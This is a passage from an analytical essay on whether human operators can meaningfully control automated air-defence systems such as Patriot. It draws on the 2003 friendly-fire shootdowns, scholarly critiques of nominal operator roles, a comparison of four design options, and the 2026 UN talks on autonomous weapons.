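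The organisation also treats a weapon as out of the loop if a person is technically on the loop but can supervise it only in a very limited way. In its view, control takes both a mental judgment and a physical act. An operator who can reach a stop button but has too little time to judge whether to press it would be capable only of the physical act.

The strength of this position is that some facts about a target do not exist until the last minute. No commander could have known in advance that the Tornado's transponder would fail or that its descent would match a missile's. The evidence that might have saved its crew, such as the track's earlier flight and the second aircraft nearby, was available only during the engagement.

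A real missile may not leave time for such control, and Human Rights Watch largely accepts this. In its review of the 2012 policy, it sets aside defences that respond automatically to incoming munitions, such as the Phalanx gun on American ships and Israel's Iron Dome, on the grounds that they carry out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment. In 2023 it said that the directive's exemption for local defence "may be legitimate".

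That concession covers much of what went wrong in Iraq. A Patriot firing automatically at ballistic missiles seems to fall under the exemption for munitions defences, and one in that mode may have killed Nathan White. The software had classified his aircraft as a munition, and airspace full of coalition flights was hardly structured. The exemption would be easier to defend if it applied only while commanders kept friendly aircraft out of the area, as Qatar did.

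### Operators with a nominal role

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that air defence has already lowered the standard of human control for other weapons. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied four that had shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. They argue that over decades designers automated one step after another, turning operators from active controllers into monitors whose job is both minimal and "impossibly complex".

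Nobody openly chose this result, because each upgrade was small. But at least 89 militaries use such systems, and their crews' daily routine has become an unspoken norm for how small the human role may be. Bode and Watts warn that a treaty requiring human control could end up approving current practice.

By their account, American law has since 1987 allowed ballistic missile defences such as Patriot to fire only after an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody has defined that phrase. Hawley thought the law had barely changed how the military develops and operates air defences, and that the military could satisfy it with little more than "a warm body" at the console. The directive's "appropriate levels" could have just as little effect.

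Bode and Watts propose three conditions for meaningful control, besides the ability to abort an attack. Operators must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the computer's output instead of simply trusting it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on the first two, since they were cut off from the wider air picture and probably didn't know how broad the software's criteria were. None of the conditions sets a minimum time, but questioning an output takes time.

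The evidence that the operator's role is nominal is weaker than the evidence for these conditions. Bode and Watts chose cases that ended in disaster, so their study cannot show how often operators do the job properly. Automation's part in most of the disasters is also doubtful. The captain of the Vincennes had minutes to decide and made the decision himself. The Tor that shot down the Ukrainian airliner was probably in manual mode, as Bode and Watts acknowledge. Their fourth case is Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. They say the level of human control over that launcher remains uncertain.

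If Riggs's sources are right, Echo Battery's refusal to fire at fifteen supposed missiles the day after White's death is a useful counterexample. The battery had the same equipment and again appeared to be under attack. But its officers had learned from White's death something about how the system fails, which is the first of the three conditions, and that seems to have been enough to give them a real role in the decision.

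### Failures that outrun the supervisor

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, doubts that even well-informed operators can catch every failure. In his 2016 work on operational risk, quoted by Bode and Watts, he argues that a complex weapon can interact with its surroundings in too many ways to test them all, so testing can reduce the risk of failure but never remove it. An operator with a veto has to recognise a failure that the designers did not foresee, in whatever time he has before the system fires.

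The time an operator has to veto an engagement shrinks when one step in the system sets off the next without a pause. The F/A-18 shootdown looks like an example. If Hawley's account is right, the battalion officer didn't know there was anything to veto until the missiles were in the air.

A fast automated system can also repeat an error before its operator catches it. Suppose a battery in automatic mode can begin a new engagement every ten seconds, and a full set of checks takes 42 seconds, as in the earlier worked example. The battery would start four engagements before its operator finished checking the first target. With fifteen false missiles on the screen and launchers ready, as Echo might have had, one bad classification rule could have killed several crews.

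People repeat their mistakes too, as the captain of USS Gettysburg did. But one way to limit a runaway battery without relying on a quick supervisor is to make it stop after a set number of automatic engagements and wait for renewed consent. However, a limit of five would have stopped an automatic defence partway through a salvo like the 14 missiles fired at Al Udeid, and it would not have saved White, who died in the first engagement.

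In *A human touch* (2016), the legal scholar Dan Saxon expects faster autonomous technology, together with the pursuit of military advantage, to make the directive's standard "ineffective and irrelevant". He also thinks the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is becoming hard to draw. He gives the example of an American anti-ship missile that the United States calls semi-autonomous, although it can fly hundreds of miles after release and find and destroy a ship without human oversight.

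The standard requires "appropriate" human judgment. If the appropriate amount depends on the circumstances, and combat keeps getting faster, less and less judgment will be appropriate. The military could then comply with the standard indefinitely without being restricted by it. The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 forecasts AI that acts while people monitor, which suggests a move in that direction.

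The Air Force's 2003 approval rule shows that commanders can put judgment ahead of speed. But it came after Iraq had fired its last ballistic missiles, so it doesn't show whether commanders would keep such a rule under missile attack.

### Four design options and the 2003 cases

All these positions allow for some automatic defence and some human part in it. They differ in practice on which decisions to automate, so it helps to ask what each arrangement would have done in Iraq and how much it would weaken the defence against a real missile.

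| Option | Tornado | F/A-18 | Cost when a real missile is inbound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for aircraft, automatic fire at ballistic missiles only | No help, since the crew apparently consented | No help, since the software saw a ballistic missile | None against ballistic missiles, some seconds against anything else |
| Tighter limits on target types and areas | Would probably have prevented it | Might have helped if the track was the aircraft | The software may ignore a missile outside the limits |
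| Self-protection off by default | Would probably have prevented it | No help | The battery may lose its radar |
| Longer warning through shared radar data | Would probably have prevented it | Uncertain | No lost seconds, but dependence on a network |

The most intuitive option is to require human consent before firing on aircraft but not on ballistic missiles, and some batteries in 2003 seem to have been set up that way already. This protects an aircraft only if the software recognises it as one, and in both fatal cases it didn't. Requiring consent for every target would close that gap, but, as with the Air Force's rule, a ballistic missile may land before the answer comes.

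The British Board wanted tighter classification criteria, which would address the misclassification itself. But, as Bode and Watts explain, a narrow profile can miss a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or comes from a different angle.

Nine ballistic missiles threatened the defended areas in 2003. Suppose tighter limits had saved all three airmen, but each missile the batteries missed because of those limits had killed 1,000 people, the figure Bertuccelli used. By a rough calculation, the limits would have saved lives overall only if they caused the batteries to miss fewer than one real missile in 3,000. If each missed missile had killed ten people, the threshold would have been one in 30. The case for tight limits is therefore much stronger around an isolated battery than around a city.

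The software could also pass a track that falls outside the limits to the crew for consent instead of ignoring it, which would turn a certain miss into a delay. This works for slower targets. Against the faster missile in the worked example, the operator had almost no time left after reading the track data, so the delay could still lead to a miss.

Limits on where the system can fire automatically are harder to get right, because both aircraft looked like missiles heading for a battery. Blocking automatic fire along the published return routes could have protected both crews, if White was on one, but an enemy who learned the routes could send missiles along them.

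Turning self-protection off would probably have saved the Tornado, because the crew could fire at it only in self-defence. The F-16 incident, in which a real anti-radiation missile damaged a radar but hurt nobody, gives some idea of the risk of turning it off. One lucky outcome doesn't make that risk small, and the troops behind a damaged radar lose their missile defence. But a commander could leave the function off until intelligence showed that the enemy had such missiles and aircraft able to deliver them. That would be the kind of advance judgment the American position relies on.

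Longer warning is the only one of these options that gives the operator more time without reducing protection. But the network has to carry independent evidence, or it may only spread a wrong label, as probably happened before the F/A-18 shootdown. Positions of friendly aircraft from AWACS would have been more useful than another Patriot's classification. Networks also fail, sometimes without the crew knowing, as on the Gettysburg. A battery therefore needs a rule for when it loses its link, and requiring the operator's consent to fire in that case would slow down the crews who are already the most exposed.

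Three of the four options would probably have saved the Tornado without giving the crew more than the minute they had. None would reliably have saved White. A prompt asking the battalion officer to confirm the launch might have, but it would also delay a launch against a real missile by a few seconds.

### Where the UN talks stand

The CCW countries' expert group on autonomous weapons adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report calls for control and human judgment to ensure that such weapons comply with the law of armed conflict. Neither his summary nor Human Rights Watch's mentions a minimum time for an operator to intervene.

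An earlier draft, the December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came closer to one. It says that states should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner", but it does not define "timely". A self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism would also satisfy the clause, so a weapon could comply without giving anyone a veto. Other clauses would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and would have states reduce automation bias. These are closer to several of the design options above than to a longer veto. In September Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to ensure that the final text keeps the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" a weapon.

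The group also dropped some wording that would have helped operators, who can hardly reject a label in seconds if they can't see what it is based on. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the draft, and that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

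Patriot would apparently fall within the report's description of an autonomous weapon. In a United Nations transcript of the session's last evening, the chair said for the record that the description depends on what a system can do. It covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a general class, such as ballistic missiles, but not one that attacks a particular formation people have identified. On that reading, even a Patriot that its crew keeps in semi-automatic mode would count.

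States already disagree about what the report asks of operators. Türkiye declared before the report's adoption that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia's delegate said afterwards that each state should decide the forms and methods of control for itself. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked in 2025 whether people could exercise control before a system selects its target, and what should determine when they exercise it. The two states' statements suggest the group never agreed on an answer.

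Campaigners hoped that the treaty's Review Conference in November would act on the report by opening negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to write a binding protocol. By September, 70 of the treaty's members, a majority, supported negotiations. But the members decide by consensus, and the conference ended on 21 November without such a mandate. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on The Guardian and the Associated Press, says that Russia obstructed the talks and that the United States did not support binding rules.

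The members agreed instead to continue work for two more years, without committing to make the result legally binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A state that wants a minimum time for operators to intervene can propose one in those talks, but any other member can block it.
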